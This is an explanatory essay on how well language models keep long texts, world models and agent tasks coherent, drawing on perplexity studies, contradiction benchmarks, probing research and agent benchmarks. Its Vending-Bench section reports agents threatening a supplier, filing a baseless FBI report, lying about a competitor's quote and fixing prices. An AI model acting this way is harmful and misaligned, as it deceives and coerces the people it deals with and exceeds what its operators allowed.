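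*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that could take in 8,192 tokens. On old books, its perplexity stopped improving once it had the most recent 2,000 tokens. Shuffling thousands of earlier tokens, or replacing them with text from a different book, made almost no difference overall.

The distant text did help the model predict a few tokens, such as names that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier. It also helped with chapter numbers. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later number rose by more than 10, which means the model gave that number a probability over 20,000 times lower.

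Copying a name or counting chapters takes little understanding of a plot, so Sun and colleagues also gave the model a multiple-choice test. Each question had a passage and six possible continuations, all from the same book. Using a single book removes many of the clues that probably helped Wu and Yang's jazz model, which was tested with wrong options taken from other pieces. The language model did poorly, and giving it more than 2,000 tokens of the book did not help.

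### What an average hides

Except for the quiz, these results depend mainly on averages, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, each with a loss of 3, and only one of them depends on distant text. That token might be the name of a murderer, which follows from a clue 200 pages earlier. If a model fails to use the clue and its loss on the name doubles to 6, the average loss rises by only 1%, from 3 to 3.03.

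The average loss can even improve. If the same model is slightly better at the other 99 tokens, with a loss of 2.96 on each, its total loss is 299.04. An evaluator who compared averages would prefer it to a model that had understood the clue.

A small average gain from longer context does not prove that a model ignores distant text either. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a proof that, if the past carries only limited information about the future, a longer context can improve the average prediction only slightly, even for a model that uses its context perfectly.

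Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, propose measuring perplexity only on the tokens that need distant text. To find these key tokens, a strong reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token qualifies if

log P(token | full context) − log P(token | short context) > 2, and log P(token | full context) > −2.

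The first condition means that the full context makes the token more than 7.4 times as likely. The second means that the token's probability with the full context is above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are still hard to predict with that context. Fewer than 10% of tokens in a collection of government reports met the first condition.

Fang and colleagues call the resulting measure LongPPL. In the example above, missing the clue raises LongPPL from about 20 (e^3) to about 403 (e^6), while ordinary perplexity stays near 20.

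They compared both measures with models' scores on three benchmarks that use long inputs. A good measure should have a strong negative correlation with these scores, because lower perplexity ought to go with higher performance.

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

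*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) shows why ordinary perplexity fails to measure long-text understanding. Llama 2, which could take in only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity on long texts as models with much longer context windows.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that the benefits of distant text are widespread. When the context doubled in length, usually more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and fewer became harder. This count includes tokens that improved by a tiny amount, so the result need not contradict Fang and colleagues. Many tokens can benefit slightly while only a few depend heavily on the distant text.

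LongPPL also has limits. A strong correlation with LongEval, for example, shows that LongPPL tracks retrieval, because LongEval tests whether a model can find a particular number in a long list. Following a plot may require more than retrieval.

Researchers now use LongPPL to monitor training. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in 109 configurations with different amounts of long text. LongPPL fell predictably as that amount increased. Their longest run continued pre-training for about 100 billion tokens, and scores on RULER were still improving at the end. This fits the experiments on artificial grammars, in which models needed more data to learn longer-range structure.

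### Questions about whole novels

A more direct way to test whether a model has followed a book is to ask about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels. Nearly all the novels were published in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The claims in each pair are almost identical, but one is true and the other false.

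A pair of claims on NoCha's website concerns *The Tainted Cup*, in which a character examines what seems to be the key to a portal. One is that she can work out what type of portal it opens, and the other is that she cannot. The second is true because the object is really the cure for a poison. A reader who knows only that she is good at such work might choose the wrong claim.

A model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing earns 25% and calling every claim true earns nothing. The highest-scoring model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8%. GPT-4 Turbo got 40.2%, although an earlier version had found every sentence hidden in a long text during a standard retrieval test. No model with openly available weights did better than guessing.

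For 121 of the pairs, annotators also judged how much of the book a reader would need. About 48% required reasoning over the whole book, and 12% required only one or two sentences. Models averaged 41.6% on the first group and 59.8% on the second. Shallow competence would produce a gap in this direction, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the second group contains only about 15 pairs.

Karpinska and colleagues put human performance at 97.4%, because other readers of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels. That figure is for single claims, whereas models have to get both claims in a pair right. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs and the four disagreements fell in different pairs, people would score about 95%, still far above the 2024 models.

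The gap was smaller a year later on a related test, *PRELUDE* (2025), in which models judge whether new material about a novel's characters contradicts the book. People were right 82% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell more than 15% short. Models also tended to report contradictions based on minor or debatable details.

When given the relevant parts of a book, more recent models seem to understand them very well. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 175 of 176 questions about long fiction when it received the right chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but it had helped vet the questions. When a basic search program chose the passages instead, each model answered only about 18%. A better search system raised this to 84% for Gemini and 90% for Claude.

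The main difficulty was therefore finding the evidence. But the answers to these questions are in identifiable chapters, so near-perfect scores do not show that a model can handle claims that depend on an entire novel.

### Planting and counting contradictions

Researchers can also create a global fault themselves, so that they know exactly where it is. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, did this with short stories, mostly fairy tales and legends. Their program works as follows:

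1. It divides a story into three acts and selects a fact from the first act that matters to the later plot.
2. It rewrites the story as if that fact were false.
3. It joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

For example, the first act might establish that a sailor cannot swim, and the third might have the sailor swim ashore. Each act makes sense by itself, as each half of Mozart's K. 310 does in the copied version, so a reader can find the contradiction only by comparing the two acts.

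People checked about 300 stories whose later acts a language model had rewritten, and confirmed a contradiction in 207. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unaltered stories and asked models which ones contained a contradiction. A model might respond to the change in style instead of the contradiction, so a harder version also requires it to point to the sentences that conflict.

The stories averaged only 731 words, but models including GPT-4o and o3-mini struggled with them. On a second set of stories, 1,200 to 4,000 words long, almost every model performed close to chance. Giving models more time to reason did not help and sometimes made them worse. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the task is hard for people too, because it strains working memory. The models tested were available in early 2025 and are several generations behind current ones.

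For stories that models write themselves, nobody knows in advance where the contradictions are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checking program based on the model o4-mini extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. Because longer stories offer more chances for error, the main measure is

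error density = contradictions / (words / 10,000).

| Model | Average words | Contradictions found per story | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. If the counts are accurate, GPT-5 produced about one contradiction in every 11 stories. Most of the contradictions the checker found involved factual details or the timeline, and they tended to occur near the middle of a story.

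The counts include only the contradictions o4-mini found, and its close predecessor o3-mini had struggled with much shorter stories. Comparing passages in pairs is easier, so o4-mini may do better than o3-mini did. But if it missed two of every three contradictions, GPT-5's true error density would be about 0.34. A model whose contradictions are subtle would also look better than one whose contradictions are obvious. Planting known contradictions in some of the stories, as Ahuja and colleagues did, would show how many o4-mini misses.

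Error density can also be misleading when stories differ in length. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models had a lower density in stories four times as long. For example, a story with one contradiction in 3,000 words has 3.3 per 10,000 words, while a story with two in 12,000 words has 1.7. The longer story looks more consistent, but its reader encounters twice as many contradictions.

### Whether judges notice

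Counting contradictions takes effort, so many developers ask a language model to rate whole stories instead. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a test of this practice that used 1,056 stories and six criteria, including coherence. The models' ratings agreed closely with people's in ranking story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. Averaging over many works probably cancels some of the errors, as with the music benchmark SongBench.

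These agreements do not show whether a judge responds to coherence or to style. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tests this with pairs of stories, one coherent and one containing a contradiction of the kind in its title. Measurements inside the models differed between the two versions where the contradiction occurred, but the models' ratings at the end of the stories did not distinguish the coherent versions from the incoherent ones. Similarly, the brains of listeners and pianists responded to scrambling that they did not report.

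A later comparison is more favorable to AI judges. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an AI judge and human readers rated 15 long generated stories. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.61 for the coherence of the story's world and 0.38 for style and creativity. The judge's coherence scores also differed from the readers' scores by about as much as the readers' scores differed from each other. With only 15 stories, however, either correlation could easily be off by 0.3, so the judge may not have been better at rating coherence than style.

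The human ratings in the same study suggest that readers care more about other qualities than about coherence. Raters gave the highest overall score, 84.5 out of 100, to a system called NarraWorld, which also led for character, plot and style. A simpler system that kept the full text in context scored higher for coherence but only 80.1 overall. The overall scores alone therefore don't show that NarraWorld was less coherent.

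Readers can detect global faults when told what to look for, as they did with shuffled articles and with claims about novels. They may still miss a contradiction when reading for pleasure. An evaluator could therefore screen judges, human or AI, by mixing in copies of some stories with a planted contradiction, much like the scrambled pieces in a listening test.

### Consistent stories without a plot

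Contradictions make global coherence easier to check in text than in music, but a story can be free of them without being well made. Suppose a model writes 9,000 words in which a woman walks along a beach and describes the waves. The story establishes few facts that later passages could contradict, so its error density could be zero. It would pass for the same reason that AAAA passes a test of repetition. Li and colleagues' list of errors goes beyond contradictions to include abandoned plot elements, but that kind of error can't occur in a story without a plot.

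Contradictions can also be deliberate. An unreliable narrator may give two accounts of the same evening, and working out which one is false may be the point of the book. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that some plot holes are harmless because they serve a symbolic purpose, but their benchmark treats these the same as any others. A model that learned to avoid every contradiction might also avoid this kind of story.

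Writers' complaints about AI fiction are mostly about problems other than coherence. *Fabula* (2026) cites 2024 research in which writers objected to repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable, moralizing endings. It also describes a blind experiment from 2025 in which models trained on particular authors imitated those authors' styles well enough to satisfy expert judges. The passages were short, so the experiment did not test whether the models could plan a novel.

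Scrambling the order of chapters could test for a plot more directly. An evaluator could swap the fourth and ninth chapters of a generated novel, correct any names or dates that no longer fit, and ask new readers to compare the two versions. If they find the swapped version just as satisfying, those chapters probably do not build on what comes before them. That would be a fault in a detective novel, but not in a collection of loosely connected adventures.

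## Tests of whether a model has learned one consistent structure

An author can avoid contradictions in a story without keeping track of the events, just as a program can end one movement in A minor without remembering the home key. Researchers therefore test whether a model's correct outputs come from a world model, a single consistent internal picture of the domain, such as a map or a board. They mostly use street maps, board games and planetary orbits, because they know exactly what the correct picture is.

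### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used records of taxi rides to train transformers on routes through Manhattan. The models were never given the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training route gives an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as "north" or "southwest", and finally a token for arrival.

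The researchers trained models on three kinds of route: the shortest routes between two points, "noisy" shortest routes that allow for varying traffic, and random walks. For new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Nearly all of the models' next turns were legal too, but that is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random breaks the rules only when that column is full. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Like the checker that passed all sixteen arrangements of A and B, this test covers too short a span.

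### Two tests on a small map

Suppose a town has eight intersections, with two-way streets between neighbours:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F | G | H |

The first test, sequence compression, uses two histories that lead to the same place. From A, a car can reach F by going east and then south, or south and then east. Either way, it can continue east twice, to G and then H. A model that allows "east, east" after one history but not the other is inconsistent.

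The second test, sequence distinction, uses histories that lead to different places. From A, "east" leads to B and "east, east" leads to C. At both B and C, the legal next turns are west, east and south, so a model that confuses the two can still get the next turn right. The difference appears one turn later, because a car can go east twice from B but only once from C.

In the Manhattan version of the compression test, the two histories also share a destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model produces after the first history, and check whether the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1% when they follow the second. If any turn is at or below 1%, the pair scores zero. The distinction test measures recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model treats as distinguishing, and precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are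 real.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The scores in the first column are rounded; no model was perfect. The random-walk model almost always told different places apart but failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers checked only one turn ahead, the model's compression score was 100%.

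The compression test is strict, so a score of 50% can come from a fairly low error rate. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, a pair would pass all 30 checks only half the time (0.977^30 ≈ 0.5). The score is also sensitive to the 1% cutoff, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids such thresholds.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

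Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their program kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets where possible, adding a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map contained streets that passed over other streets, and some that were labelled northwest but ran east. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

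To test whether this mattered in practice, they replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns, as if a driver had met a closed road. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a random detour at each turn | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

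The shortest-route model's training data contained only the best routes, so a wrong turn put it in a situation the data didn't cover. Random walks include many strange routes, which probably explains why the model trained on them did much better. Even so, its success rate fell to 51% when the researchers forced it to take its least likely legal turn 75% of the time.

### Board states inside a game model

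Much of the evidence that models form world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with no picture of the board. The researchers could then tell what was on each square by using probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They also changed the model's internal representation of the board, and in certain situations this controlled its moves.

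At first, only complicated probes worked. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that earlier simple probes had failed because they classified pieces on the board as "black" or "white", and that much simpler probes than the complicated ones succeed with "mine" and "yours" instead. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from a wider range of models, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

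Vafa and colleagues applied their own tests to two Othello models. The model trained on synthetic games scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction recall. When 10% of its moves were random detours, 97% of its games remained legal. The model trained on championship games scored 0% and 27% on the same measures, and only 5% of its games remained legal with the same rate of detours. The two models had scored about equally on older tests. As with the taxi routes, the model trained on expert examples did worse than the one trained on more varied play.

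### A good map and a lost driver

In their reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the conclusion about the random-walk taxi model. They examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the car's position at least 90% of the time. They could also predict which intersection came next for 89% of legal turns.

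To check that the model uses this map, the researchers edited its internal representation of the car's position so that the car seemed to be at another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position, a turn it never chose without the edit.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's errors to how it stores positions. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, but the pattern for the current one is normally strong enough to stand out. It weakens when a car has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the car's true position. These conditions occurred together in 0.1% of the situations in ordinary routes but 5.4% of those in the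 test routes used to draw the map. On this explanation, the model has learned the street layout well but sometimes loses track of the car's position.

A low score on the compression test does not prove that a model treats one place as two. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model's internal position was correct after both histories, so the errors arose later, during the continuation. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the same histories lowered the score from 98% to 17%.

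When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, they partly repaired the model. The compression score rose from 52% to 69%, and success with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%.

Their defence does not extend to the models trained on the two kinds of shortest route, in which they could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues reported that probes found the correct position more than 90% of the time in the same kinds of model, but they used a different sort of probe and averaged over examples from ordinary routes, which gives busy intersections more weight. For these models, the original conclusion that the map is poor still looks right.

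### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict well without having learned the rule that generated its data. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

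Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, and had it predict the force at the others. Its predictions were poor, although a model that already kept track of masses and distances should need few examples.

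In a larger version of the experiment, a search program looked for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance. The program found Newton's law all five times when given predictions from a simple method that used the true masses and positions, so the task was feasible. The model may not follow any of the formulas found from its own predictions, because the program returns a formula even if the predictions fit no simple rule.

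The same study found that Othello models tend to confuse boards that have the same legal next moves, which is like confusing B with C in the small town. But the models still kept a good deal of information about the board. Training on lists of moves raised a transformer's accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more discs, from 75% to 96%.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure with orbits partly to how the model received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small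 errors would not build up.

The amount of context then determined what the model learned. With only the two most recent positions, a probe could recover the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, it could recover the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The model with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately.

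A model that lacks the structure a tester expects may therefore have learned a different one, such as Kepler's instead of Newton's. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and did not repeat the original test with a new task, so they have not shown that either model would pass it. Their result also shows that using a long context is different from having a deep explanation. In physics, a rule that connects neighbouring moments can generate an entire orbit, but in Mozart's K. 310, the last two chords do not determine the key in which the second theme must return.

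### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A large language model's answers about a structure do not always agree with the examples it produces. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme but fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answers that the word does not rhyme.

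Examiners assume that anyone who can answer a few well-chosen questions about a concept understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, passing the same exam is weaker evidence that they understand them.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example that met certain conditions and 40% of the time at editing one. The reported failure rate for recognizing examples is 55%, but 100% on that scale means guessing, so the models answered wrongly about 28% of the time.

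Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of understanding. A person can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks for comparison.

A separate test avoids this difficulty by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, and later has to say which it is. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. The rate already varied greatly between models in early 2025, and these figures are weak evidence about current models.

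### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that is inconsistent in some tasks may still plan in others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, although they had guessed that it was writing word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote towards a different rhyme. When they inserted a chosen word into the plans for 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

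*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" instead of "a" if the next word will be "accountant". Mozart's rewritten lead-in to the second theme of K. 310 is a musical example of backward planning.

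The largest Qwen-3 model whose internal activity was examined, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and boosting the activity for the planned word made it more likely to choose "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". In couplets, the larger models often identified a rhyme in advance but did not shape the rest of the line to suit it.

Other studies also give mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found information about the coming rhyme in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. *What's the plan?* reports that altering internal activity can change the rhyme in many models. The studies use different interventions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and Rui's result shows that information can be present inside a model without affecting its output, a problem that also complicates brain imaging.

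The poetry results show that next-token training can produce some planning. But a line of verse is only a few words long, so these results don't show that a model can plan a novel or keep its facts consistent.

### How far the results extend to large models

The taxi models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained only on routes. Large language models are trained on far more varied material, and variety seemed to help with both taxi routes and Othello. Greater size alone may not help. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk model handled forced detours successfully 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the large one.

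Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models directly, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified answer, but scored only 21% for compression because it often accepted a new statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. In the orbit study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did poorly at inferring forces from ten examples. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. All these models are now several generations old.

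Evaluators therefore have good reason to run such tests on current models, but cannot assume that the models will fail. Forced detours are particularly useful because they measure the failure that matters to users. An inconsistent map makes this failure likely, as it did for the shortest-route models, but a model with an accurate map can still fail. To fix the problem, a developer also has to find out whether the model lacks an accurate map or loses track of its position on the map.

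### Looking for key and form inside music models

Researchers have begun to use probes on music models too. *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024) looked for notes, intervals, scales, chords, chord progressions, time signatures and tempo inside MusicGen and Jukebox, another audio model. According to *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), the probes showed that some layers of the models represent these concepts more strongly than others. The 2025 paper also points out that probes can find only what researchers already know to look for, and proposes a method for discovering concepts that nobody has specified.

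These features are mostly local. The chord progressions in the 2024 study have four chords of half a second each, so one progression lasts two seconds. Finding that a model represents a progression would not show whether it keeps track of a home key for several minutes.

The two taxi tests could be adapted to check whether a music model keeps track of the home key. To test distinction, an evaluator could write one opening in A minor and another in C major, and follow both with the same minute of music in C major. A model that keeps track of the home key should make a return to A minor more likely after the first opening than after the second. To test compression, the evaluator could put two different openings in A minor before that same minute, and the model should make the return about equally likely after each. The two probabilities would not have to match exactly, because different openings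 also introduce different themes, and music has no equivalent of an illegal turn to provide a clear standard.

Researchers could then use a probe to look for a record of the home key inside the model during the shared passage. If they found A minor, they could change the record to C major and let the model finish the piece. If the ending also changed key, the model must have been using that record.

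## Long tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending emails. The program returns the result of each action so the model can choose the next one. An agent is globally coherent when its many sensible steps together achieve the goal. Listeners may not mind if a piece of music ends in the wrong key, but an agent that loses track of its task tends to leave evidence, such as software that doesn't run or a business that goes bankrupt.

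### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task, H steps, that an agent can finish with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing | Steps with an 80% chance of finishing |
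|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can finish tasks ten times as long as one that gets 99% right, but a test of single steps would show little difference between them. Short tests can therefore make progress look slow even while the length of tasks that models can finish grows exponentially.

The formula underestimates how many steps an agent can get through if the agent corrects its mistakes. If an agent goes wrong in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of these errors in time, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it can get through 693 steps instead of 69. The formula overestimates the number of steps if one mistake makes the next more likely.

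It also leaves out faults that come from conflicts between steps. For example, a software agent might write a function in step 3 that stores the fourth of May as 04/05, and another in step 40 that reads 04/05 as the fifth of April. Each function works by itself, just as each act of a self-contradictory story can make sense by itself.

Such conflicts can multiply quickly, because 100 steps make 4,950 pairs and 200 steps make 19,900. If every pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflicting, and no step failed by itself, an agent would get through 100 steps without a conflict 61% of the time, but 200 steps only 14%. Under the simple formula, doubling the task would reduce 61% only to 37%. Most pairs of steps in a real project are unrelated, so the decline is usually slower than in this example.

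### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test how errors build up. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

If the numbers are 12, −5, 30 and 8, the running totals should be 12, 7, 37 and 45. If a model writes 9 instead of 7 in the second turn, its next two totals will be wrong (39 and 47) even though it adds correctly from then on.

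The researchers first had seven models answer without working through the problem in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

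To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that point when the record was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a pattern of mistakes. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had a related weakness: a few forced detours were enough to cause errors.

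Errors in the record did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models had been trained with rewards for correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When given many words at once, large models that had to answer immediately could add at most six numbers with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 additions.

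GPT-5 had already made "errors always accumulate" a poor argument against long tasks in 2025. But the task Sinha and colleagues used, adding numbers, requires little organization, because the order doesn't matter and the instructions supply the whole plan. They consider improvement on this task necessary for long real-world tasks, but not sufficient.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent has to plan for itself while running a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but a run can last more than 200 simulated days and usually takes about 25 million tokens. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

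The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods. Each model had five runs, and one person with no knowledge of the task did it once for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Net worth in the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The average would mislead an owner who planned to leave one agent in charge of one machine.

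Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock on the morning of that date, before the goods arrived later that day. A person could have waited and checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku, after checking its inventory once, threatened a supplier with legal destruction unless the supplier paid $30,926.50 within one second.

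Many of the messages in these runs follow plausibly from earlier ones. If a business has closed, a further fee looks unauthorized, and it makes sense to report it. But the agent never went back to check whether the goods had arrived, so a long series of locally sensible steps took it further from its goal.

Memory limits don't explain the breakdowns well. The agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after this window had filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a longer window. Across nine models, the day the window filled correlated only weakly with the day sales stopped (0.17), although nine models are too few to rule out a much stronger relationship.

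These models are now old, and the benchmark has changed. According to the research group Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Its main score is still an average over five runs.

A higher balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by the benchmark's maker, Andon Labs, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In another case, the model planned to make a rival depend on it for goods so it could dictate the rival's prices. When it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start fixing prices.

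Making a rival dependent requires a plan that connects many actions, so this behaviour is in one sense more coherent than the early breakdowns. It also shows that an agent can act coherently but unacceptably. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some recent evaluations therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

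### Code that passes its tests

An automatic score can also miss faults in finished work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real problem reports from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

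Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests.

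Only some of the rejections concern global coherence. In those cases, the change didn't fit the surrounding software because it broke other parts of the program or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes didn't solve the reported problem. The human solutions altered only about 17 lines on average, so the study mostly tests whether an agent can fit a small piece into a large program that people have already organized.

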